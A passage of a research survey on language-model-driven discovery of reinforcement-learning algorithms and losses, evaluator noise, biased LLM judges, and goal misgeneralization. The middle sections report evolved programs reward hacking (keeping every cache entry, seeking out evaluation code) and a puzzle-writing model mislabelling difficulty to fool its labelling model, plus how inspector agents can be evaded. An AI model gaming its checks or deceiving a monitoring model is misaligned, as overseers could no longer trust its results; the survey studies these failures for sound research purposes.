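VAD-CFR's volatility tracking made almost no difference on the test games. Li and colleagues wrote a shorter version, WOP-CFR, that keeps only the forecast, the forgetting and the delay. Its exploitability was about six times VAD-CFR's on the training games but 24% lower on the test games, so some of VAD-CFR's complexity was overfitting.

The 500-round delay may fit the conditions of the search, since it is half of the 1,000 rounds used for scoring. Someone who stopped after 400 rounds would have no average strategy to use.

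The other search improved a method that builds a population of strategies by repeatedly training new ones against a mixture of the old. It produced stronger evidence of transfer. On thousands of randomly generated games with three to five players, which share no cards, bids or dice with the training games, both the evolved algorithm and a version the researchers simplified beat every established method tested. But each result comes from a single search, so another run might find different mechanisms.

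### Whole update rules with the usual parts forbidden

POISE and AlphaEvolve both started from strong algorithms. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) instead had language models write complete update rules and forbade the standard ingredients, such as policy gradients, learned values and bootstrapping. They kept the policy network and optimizer fixed. The models could rewrite one major part of a rule or combine two rules, preferably ones with different code.

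Each candidate rule trained five agents in each of five environments, which included balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated two-legged cheetah run. One generation of candidates took about 30 hours on four GPUs. In two searches per language model, the best rules scored 0.65 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.37 to 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two winning rules, both from GPT-5.2, learn to predict the results of the agent's actions. CG-FPD uses these predictions to simulate many short sequences of actions, refines the most promising ones, and trains the policy to copy their first action. DF-CWP-CP adjusts the policy directly by differentiating through the predictions. The table gives their returns on the five environments left out of the search. The hand-designed methods include PPO, A2C and SAC, a standard method for robot control.

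| Environment | Best hand-designed method | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

Both rules did far better on Swimmer and far worse on Walker. Their settings were tuned after the search, so these returns are close to the best the rules can do. Still, the rules competed on several tasks without any value estimates.

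The score counted an agent's best return at any point in training, so it did not penalize rules whose agents later got worse, as they often did. When Sygkounas and colleagues added a bootstrapped value estimate to CG-FPD's planner, the rule's best returns fell in all three environments tested, but its results varied less between runs. A designer who wanted reliable training might prefer that version, even though the search's score would rank it lower.

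### Neural rules, formulas and code

The comparison by Goldie and colleagues helps to show when a language model is the right tool. Besides neural rules and language-model proposals, they tested distillation, which trains a new network or fits a formula to reproduce the outputs of a neural rule. This can use artificial inputs, so it needs no extra experience from agents. Their overall ratings were:

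| Method | Agent experience needed | Search time | Readability | Ability to use many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rule | High | Slow | Poor | Best |
| Distilled into a network of equal size | No extra | Slow | Poor | Good |
| Distilled into a formula | No extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Poor |
| Written by a language model | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

When the optimizer used only parameters, gradients and momentum, the language model's version performed best on both the meta-training environments and unseen ones, probably helped by its tuned learning rates. In another test, the neural rule was an optimizer with a memory, and the language model started from Adam. The language model's final optimizer was very close to Adam and transferred better than the neural rule.

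Goldie and colleagues could not use a language model for Learned Policy Gradient because they found no practical published algorithm to start from. Distilling that rule into another network raised its average return on unseen games, though results varied widely. Distilling other rules into equal-sized networks sometimes improved their transfer too, but it couldn't fix a rule that had failed to learn.

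Formulas worked for PPO's drift function, which has few inputs. For optimizers, the fitted formulas were sometimes almost constant or produced invalid numbers in new environments. Even the successful formulas contained so many constants that they were hard to read. Goldie and colleagues conclude that turning a neural rule into a formula is unlikely to improve its performance, contrary to what Chen and colleagues suggested in their work on Lion.

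People have simplified discovered rules more successfully than automatic fitting has. The hand-written formula for Discovered Policy Optimisation matched its network, and WOP-CFR beat VAD-CFR on the test games. This is probably because an automatic fit is meant to reproduce everything a rule does, including its overfitting, while people kept the few features that seemed to matter.

### Invention or recombination

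Most of the ideas in these algorithms build on published work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of WOP-CFR draw on two earlier versions of CFR. Sygkounas and colleagues describe their own results as "novel recombinations" of existing mechanisms. When the prompt forbade the usual methods, GPT-5.2 turned to planning with a learned model, which is also an established approach. The prompt also ruled out cross-entropy methods and imitation, but CG-FPD refines its plans with the cross-entropy method and trains the policy to imitate them.

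The results of *RLDISCOVER* suggest that some large gains come from catching up with existing practice. On nine movement tasks, the searches started once from the researchers' own SAC code and once from stronger open-source versions. The median gain was 20% from the weaker start and 2.6% from the stronger one. On four of the nine tasks, the program evolved from the weaker code still scored below the unmodified open-source code. The small gains are uncertain because the researchers chose the best of five finalists by their scores in the final three training runs.

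The evolved programs also show some evidence of invention. SAC keeps two value estimates and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating value. Several evolved programs instead shift gradually between the lower estimate and the average of the two, a schedule that, according to *RLDISCOVER*, had never been proposed for SAC. Programs for walking and running shifted toward the lower estimate during training, while those for driving and handling objects shifted toward the average. The researchers also tested four of the evolved programs on eight tasks other than their own. Three improved on the starting algorithm in six or seven of those tasks, while the fourth, which relied on fixed step counts, did so in only two.

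VAD-CFR also discounts negative regrets faster and delays averaging longer than people had done before, and these choices account for much of its performance. A new combination of old parts can also be an advance. GRPO, for example, is largely PPO with a group average in place of a learned value estimate, and researchers regard it as a distinct algorithm.

On this evidence, language models have mostly recombined known ideas, adding some new details that matter. The searches encourage this by starting from published algorithms, limiting which parts the model may change, and keeping changes that quickly score well. DiscoRL started from random weights and developed predictions that nobody had defined, but its rule is much harder to read than the algorithms written by language models. The models named in these studies are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the results may understate what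 language models can now invent.

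## What automated evaluators reward and how they are exploited

A language model can write almost any program as a candidate loss or algorithm, but the search keeps only candidates that score high enough on its evaluator. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe how this works in AlphaEvolve. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. The description influences what the language model proposes, but the evaluation function determines which programs count as improvements, and it may leave out things the designers wanted.

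The score of a candidate $c$ can be written as

$$S(c) = Q(c) + b(c) + \varepsilon,$$

where $Q$ is the quality the designers care about, $b$ is the evaluator's systematic error for that candidate, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The search keeps candidates with a high $S$. A candidate can win because $\varepsilon$ happened to be large, because the evaluator favours something irrelevant such as a familiar style, or because the program exploits a fault that makes $b$ enormous. Repeating the evaluation averages out $\varepsilon$ but does nothing about $b$.

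### Selection on noise

Suppose a search scores 100 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 0.70, and the noise in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 100 such draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the search will typically report a best accuracy of about 0.825, which is 0.125 too high. With 1,000 candidates, the average overestimate grows to 0.162.

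Now suppose the candidates' true quality does vary, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The winner's score is on average 0.128 above the mean, but only 0.005 of that is real. Scoring each candidate four times halves the noise and raises the real gain to 0.009. Using the same compute to score 400 candidates once each raises it only to 0.006. When noise is much larger than the real differences, scoring each candidate more accurately helps more than searching through more candidates.

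*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) found this problem in a search for training objectives, in which a language model rewrote the objective of a program that ranks hotels in search results. The main score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant hotels are near the top. Removing one component of an objective usually changed the score by less than 0.005, while the margin of error on the small dataset used for selection was 0.007 to 0.009.

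Scores rose steadily during the search, but on about 60,000 held-out queries the best evolved objective beat its starting program by only 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero. A random search with the same budget did at least as well, and ordinary tuning of a standard method beat both. Adding expert knowledge to the prompt made the search faster, but neither this nor detailed diagnostic feedback improved results on held-out queries. Enlarging the validation set from 1,600 to 6,000 queries was the only change that helped. It halved the noise and tripled the gain on held-out queries.

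Selection probably also inflated the winning scores in the searches behind DiscoPOP and POISE. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar gap in an AlphaEvolve search for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The evolved programs improved on the starting program less in the final tests than they had during the search.

### Judges that share a bias

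When a language model does the scoring, some of its errors are systematic. For example, it may score text from its own model family too highly, so a search in which one family both proposes and judges could drift towards whatever that family tends to score highly.

This is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, therefore compared how different judges treated the same answers. Judges from four families of open models compared answers to 194 prompts, and no judge rated its own answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

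| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

Adjusted for answer quality, the Qwen and Yi judges' biases toward their own families are the same size. A simpler calculation, which compares each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, gives an apparent bias of 0.160 for Qwen and almost zero for Yi, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

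The effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human ratings of the answers, although the two human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Familiarity may explain part of the effect. On average, judges assigned each token of same-family text about twice the probability they assigned to text from other families, and controlling for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the verdict in 55% of cases.

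Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop automated judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and removing the models' names eliminated only about 8% of this bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that the bias can also pass through training data, with judges favouring models trained on text from the judge's related models. Its measure of this preference was 8.9% when the text came from a model in the same series as the judge and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family.

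Judges do not always favour their own model family, however. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

These figures don't apply directly to a search for losses. In the DiscoPOP search, GPT-4 rated answers from Gemma models, not its own. A judge that gave every Gemma answer the same bonus would not change the ranking of the losses. The bias matters only if it differs between candidates, for example if one loss makes the trained model write more like the judge. That loss would score higher for reasons unrelated to quality, and more ratings from the same judge would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

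### Documented cases of reward hacking

Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They call reward hacking a frequent failure but give no rate. In one experiment, the evolved program created its own kind of list with a different meaning of "length". Another user said that when a search had seemed to be doing well, often "it was cheating".

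An accidental change to a program can be enough to exploit a gap in its evaluator. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for ways to shrink the KV cache, the memory in which a language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed. Each candidate policy had to choose which entries to keep. Two policies scored 95.6, the same as a model with no compression, because a mutation had dropped a small piece of code and they kept every entry. The evaluator did not check how many entries a policy returned.

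The researchers added the missing check and repaired the policies. With 88% of the cache discarded, the repaired policies scored 68.2 and 27.0 on the full benchmark, compared with 84.6 for the study's best policy.

The same fault appeared in a longer run, this time in code that comments in the file told the language model not to edit. The search software did not enforce those comments. Earlier in the run, the search had found a genuine policy that scored within about half a point of the study's best, but the faulty program replaced it as the top candidate, and the search did not keep it.

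In the CloudCast task, a program has to plan cheap data transfers between cloud providers, and its score is $1/(1+\text{cost})$. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel inspected programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) and found some that looked for the evaluation code and tried to use it to test possible answers. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01 (a cost of about \$99), while the hacks typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded every program that scored above 0.015. This assumes that no genuine program can bring the cost below about \$66, and it misses any hack that scores 0.015 or less.

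The weaknesses of a neural network evaluator are harder to list. Mikayel Samvelyan describes a 2024 example in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. His team built a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers could find the model's weaknesses. A classifier scored each prompt by the probability that the model's answer was unsafe. The search found some prompts that worked, but it also filled its archive of results with useless ones, which were so unusual that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe. The team switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time, which proved harder to exploit.

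### Criticism before the search

The AlphaEvolve interface includes a critique agent that checks an experiment for known kinds of reward hacking before the search starts. Users can also run the evaluation function on a test program before starting a full search, which may take days. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critique agent was effective at finding common hacks, but that new ones still often emerged during the search.

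The mathematicians dealt with these problems by running a short search, looking at the results, rewriting the evaluation function and starting again. Sometimes the score gave too little guidance. One user wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible, but the score didn't measure progress towards a solution. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing incomplete solutions with a high penalty for each missed edge.

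In this process, people change the target between searches, but the evaluation function stays fixed during each search. The critique agent can warn only about kinds of failure that its developers have described or that it can infer from the set-up.

### A second agent that inspects candidates

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, a search system that checks programs during the search. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that fail this check cannot become parents of later programs.

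The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of about 2.636. Without the inspector, some of the stronger model's programs received scores above ten billion. The table shows averages over two runs, except for the last column, which gives the best result from either run. The researchers later removed all scores above 3 from the runs without an inspector.

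| Model writing the programs | Inspector | Programs per run | Flagged as hacks | Best remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more hacks and therefore need the inspector more. These results fit the first claim, but they come from two models on one task. When the stronger model also had access to a database of past attempts, the share of flagged programs rose to 16.6%.

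The evidence that the inspector improved the search is weaker. The researchers write that it helped the stronger model, but the best remaining scores are identical to five decimal places. For the smaller model, the inspector used part of the budget without finding any hacks, and the final score was lower. Removing scores above 3 worked at least as well, but only because people already knew roughly what a good score was. Designers looking for a new loss function usually have no such cutoff.

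The smaller model was the inspector, even for the larger model's code, and the study does not measure how many hacks it missed. Even a low miss rate may not be enough, because a single missed hack can decide the result of a run if it has the highest score. The stronger model's runs produced about 26 flagged programs each. If an inspector independently missed one hack in twenty, there would be a 74% chance that at least one of 26 got through.

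With an inspector, a program also has to look legitimate as well as score well, so the search selects for hacks that the inspector fails to recognize. Dharna and colleagues describe how this can happen in a system that generated programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills they required, with the aim of covering every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments that described its simple puzzles as requiring advanced skills, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers solved this by giving the labelling model the code without the comments.

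### Audits on held-out data

Patel and Patel audit a search by re-scoring the selected programs on data the search never used, to find out whether the improvement is real. They also check beforehand whether the search is worth running. A person builds one candidate from ideas in the published literature, and its gain must be at least 2.5 times the noise.

Their second search passed this check. The language model could now change the whole ranking program, including its input features and the combination of models. About 70% of the gain in the search score carried over to the held-out queries. All three runs beat the tuned standard method, the best by 0.0057, which is well outside the margin of error. The prompts included lessons published by the winners of a 2013 competition on the same data, so the search did not find all the main ideas by itself.

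The audit also showed that an unfair comparison can change which method wins. When the researchers trained on the full dataset, the evolved program beat a standard method tuned on the small dataset, but lost when they retuned the standard method on the full one. The evolved program won again only after they gave it comparable settings.

An audit does not give the search another target to optimize as long as its results do not influence the search. If researchers ran twenty searches and kept the one with the best audit score, they would be selecting on noise in the audit. An audit that uses the same evaluator as the search also cannot detect a fault in the score. For example, the cache policies that discarded nothing would have scored just as well on new text.

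### Hidden datasets in DiscoGen

DiscoGen, which Goldie and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, includes the audit in every task. A language-model agent develops an algorithm on one group of datasets, and DiscoGen then tests the algorithm on datasets the agent has no information about. DiscoGen creates the code for this test only after the agent has finished. It also overwrites any changes the agent made to files outside its assignment. Overwriting such changes would have prevented the second failure in the cache study.

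Each task specifies an area of machine learning, the parts of the program that the agent may write, the datasets and the kind of score. For an area with $m$ such parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the surrounding program, the number of tasks is generally

$$N = 6b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1).$$

The factor of 6 is three kinds of score multiplied by two starting points, empty files or working standard code. The last bracket is the number of ways to assign the datasets to development, testing or neither, with at least one for development and one for testing. Language modelling, with three parts, four datasets and two versions, has 4,200 tasks. The total across all areas is about 99 billion, but 98% of these tasks belong to multi-agent reinforcement learning, so the total overstates how varied the tasks are. Goldie and colleagues recommend sampling the areas separately to correct for this.

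The table gives the full Elo ratings from DiscoBench, the fixed set of tasks on which the standard algorithms beat three open models. Elo is the system used to rank chess players.

| | Rating on development datasets | Rating on hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | 1,129 | 1,144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

The standard algorithms had a larger lead on hidden datasets than on development datasets, which the researchers see as a sign of overfitting. However, GPT-OSS also did better on the hidden datasets, and Elo scores are relative, so one system's rating can rise because others do worse. The failed attempts are more direct evidence, because agents often wrote code that worked only with the exact data dimensions of the development datasets.

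Goldie and colleagues then used DiscoGen to improve an agent's instructions. Over 30 rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2, using the agent's earlier results to try to raise its scores on the hidden datasets. One version used the same task in all 30 rounds, and others used 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The researchers tested the resulting prompts on DiscoBench, including areas not used in the rewriting.

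| Tasks used to improve the prompt | Development datasets, familiar areas | Hidden datasets, familiar areas | Hidden datasets, new areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1,063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,047 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

Performance on hidden datasets improved with the number of tasks. In the new areas, the improvement was small, and the confidence intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap. The development scores show no such pattern. In the familiar areas, choosing by development score would have selected the prompt based on five tasks, which performed much worse on hidden datasets than the one based on 30.

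In this experiment, the hidden datasets tested the algorithms, but Sonnet also received the scores on them and tried to raise those scores through the prompt. This added a loop of optimization above the agent, so the researchers needed DiscoBench as a further test on data that nothing had been optimized on. DiscoBench can serve this purpose only while it stays out of training data. Now that it is public, future models may learn from it, so Goldie and colleagues plan a private version with datasets they have not named.

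## Whether a learned objective is a means or a new goal

Even with a sound evaluator, a search can select an objective that looks nothing like the score used to select it. In the one-step example, the best way to reach 1 was to aim for 5. This mismatch is harmless as long as the objective is only a means to a good score. But if a trained agent keeps pursuing the objective where it no longer helps, the search has in effect given the agent a new goal.

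### The optimal reward problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated two functions that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. A fitness function $F$ scores the agent's whole history $h$ and expresses what the designer, or natural selection, favours. An internal reward $r$ is what the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big],$$

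where $A(r)$ is an agent that learns from $r$, $E$ is an environment drawn at random, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the search may try. This is the two-loop problem with the reward function as the meta-parameter and fitness as the meta-objective. The solution depends on the agent as well as the world, so two agents with different learning algorithms may need different rewards.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved hunger for one step and added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return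 of each action in each state. The table gives the best reward function.

| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Best internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Agents were hungry most of the time, so the difference of 0.04 between the first two rows matters most. This difference is a penalty for thirst, and every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone had such a penalty. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents drank far more often and ate too little.

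The corners changed from one lifetime to the next, so each agent had to learn where to go, but the search could store the need for water in the reward because that need never changed.

Another experiment put the food in boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less while a box was half-open, so the agents learned to open empty boxes. When food arrived, they could eat at once, while agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

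For those first 10,000 steps, opening boxes earned no fitness, and the agents did it because they were rewarded for it. The search kept that reward only because it led to food later. The objective was therefore the goal of the agent's learning algorithm, but the search used it as a means to fitness.

### Why limited agents need other rewards

An agent can sometimes do better by the designer's reward when it learns from a different, internal reward. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), attributes this to the agent's limits. If the search for an internal reward can also choose the designer's own reward, the best internal reward does at least as well as the designer's. It can do better only if the agent fails to find the best policy for the designer's reward because it lacks foresight, memory or learning ability.

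To test this, Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird looking for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, but reaching a worm could take up to eight steps. When the worm was out of range, every action looked equally good and the bird moved at random. The researchers let the search add a bonus of $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus made the bird explore systematically. At some planning depths, it then did at least as well as a bird that used the designer's reward and planned two steps further ahead. At depths of eight or more, no internal reward could improve on the designer's.

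In a variant, the bird could plan as far ahead as necessary but couldn't see a worm until it reached it.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 |
| Agent that also remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 |

With the designer's reward, the bird ate about 700 times less than it would have by moving at random. The best internal reward weighted eating at 0.147 and the bonus for neglected actions at 0.989, so it mostly rewarded something the designer did not care about. A more capable agent trained on this reward might pass up worms whenever roaming earned more reward. A reward that makes up for an agent's weakness can therefore do harm once the weakness is gone, which is a reason to search for a new reward when the agent improves.

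In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call such results weak mitigation because the results show only that helpful rewards exist. Finding such a reward can take thousands of simulated lifetimes, and a designer could have used that compute for a better agent instead.

### Ackley and Littman's evolved evaluations

People wrote the fitness function in these experiments. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, had built a simulation without one. As Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe it in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, agents moved around a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated the agent's current situation, and its weights stayed fixed for the agent's life. The action network chose moves, and learning adjusted it according to whether the evaluation had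 risen or fallen since the previous step. Agents that stored enough energy could reproduce, with mutations, while others starved or were killed by predators.

The researchers found that populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest before extinction. Those with learning alone came close, and those with evolution alone were far behind. Early on, the genes that made food attractive hardly varied across the population, while the genes for the agents' initial behaviour varied a lot. Later this reversed, with agents approaching food from birth but differing more in how they evaluated it.

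Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn a behaviour gives evolution time to make it innate. The result also suggests that selection preserves a learned objective only while agents need it. Once approaching food was innate, an agent could do it regardless of how its evaluation network rated food, so its behaviour was poor evidence of its objective.

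Learning can also work against selection. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found in another simulated world that agents rewarded for energy learned to mate less. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) tests an algorithm that continually adjusts the rewards as the environment changes, since a fixed reward can limit how well agents adapt.

### What learned rewards capture

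Trying thousands of reward functions one by one is practical only in tiny environments. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) evolved reward functions as programs, and Sorg, Lewis and Singh's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010) improved them by gradient steps while the agent was learning.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) made the reward function a recurrent network that takes the agent's whole history as input. The agent learned only from this network's output, and meta-gradients adjusted the network to raise the designers' reward over the agent's lifetime. A lifetime could include thousands of updates, so the researchers truncated the meta-gradient and used a learned estimate of the remaining return.

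In one task, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values in every lifetime. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C in the first few episodes and then return to the better one, while it discouraged visits to B throughout. In another task, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalize the object that was still best. This made the agent's policy more random, so it adapted faster after the swap, but the penalty would have been a mistake if the designers had cancelled the swap.

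Zheng and colleagues argue that a reward stores what to do, while a policy stores how to do it. To test this, they trained new agents whose controls were reversed, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that used Q-learning instead of the original algorithm. The learned reward helped all of them because it depended on what happened in the world, not on particular actions. RL², which transfers a policy, had done better than the learned reward under the original conditions but did poorly with reversed controls.

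Language models can write rewards as program code, just as they write losses. Eureka (2023) has a language model propose reward functions, trains an agent on each, and returns the results to the model for another attempt. Text2Reward, published a month earlier, also uses a language model to write shaping rewards, and REvolve (2024) evolves reward functions using human feedback. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar search to the rewards that train language models to reason. These systems still fit the formula for the optimal reward problem, with the language model writing $r$ and a task score or human judgements serving as $F$.

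### A loss outside the agent and a goal inside it

All these rewards are separate functions that designers can inspect, edit or delete. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training might also produce a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches possible actions for those that do well by some internal criterion. They called this mesa-optimization. The internal criterion may differ from the training objective, because training selects for good behaviour on the training tasks, and many criteria can lead to the same behaviour there.

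A learned loss $\ell_\eta$ and an internal criterion $g_\theta$ act at different points:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\,\ell_\eta(\theta) \quad\text{(training)}, \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'}\, g_\theta(s,a') \quad\text{(acting)}.$$

If the designers delete $\eta$ after training, the agent behaves exactly as before. They can't delete $g_\theta$ this way because it is part of the agent's own parameters, possibly spread over millions of them. The learned loss helps shape $g_\theta$, but the two can differ, just as $g_\theta$ can differ from a human-written reward.

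Some agents do not fit this division. The worm-hunting birds calculated the internal reward of possible futures before every move, so the learned reward was their goal, even though it consisted of two weights that anyone could read. A Q-learning agent, by contrast, uses reward only to update its estimates and can then act without it.

### Goal misgeneralization

Experiments have shown that agents can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on randomly generated game levels, then changed one regularity that had held during training.

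| Task | During training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin placed at random | Ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Cheese maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese placed at random | Went to the top right corner |
| Shape maze | Goal is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of cases |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

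The agents kept their skills, and in CoinRun they still avoided enemies and obstacles on the way to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the intended goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct and the agents scored badly on it. More varied training helped. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test.

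To distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path was better explained by a goal or by a policy with no goal. In a small grid world where they could calculate the probability of each explanation, an agent that reliably went to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck elsewhere.

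The CoinRun agents also provide evidence that an agent can pursue a different goal from the learned objective that trains it. PPO trains the policy using the value estimates of a second network, the critic. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on its estimates. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. This suggests that the critic and the policy had learned different proxies for the reward.

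None of this demonstrates mesa-optimization, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. "Move right" may be a simple tendency that involves no search. If an agent does plan, greater capability can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarded. If the reward model is biased, a more accurate world model lets the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

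The choice of meta-objective can help prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99 of 100 levels, and a policy scores 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. A policy that always runs to the end averages 0.99, so training that comes within 1% of the best average can produce it. On the remaining level, its regret (the gap between its score and the best possible score) is 1, the largest possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average return, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

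### Whether reward becomes the goal

An agent could also end up pursuing the reward signal itself. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that common policy-gradient methods don't produce this outcome by default. Reward enters training as a number that makes some actions more likely in some situations. If an agent gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to do that, such as recognizing rubbish and moving towards it. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent was already having them when it acted.

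Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, such as reaching the bin. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people care more about food and friends than about their number of descendants, so selecting for something need not produce an agent that pursues it. How often training does produce such an agent is an empirical question.

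Turner has since withdrawn one of the supporting arguments. A robot trained from scratch has no concept of reward at first, but a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. Turner maintains the main claim in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, arguing that models that hard-code test answers are exploiting a badly specified task and need not care about the reward signal. One commenter replied that this distinction "might not be very natural".

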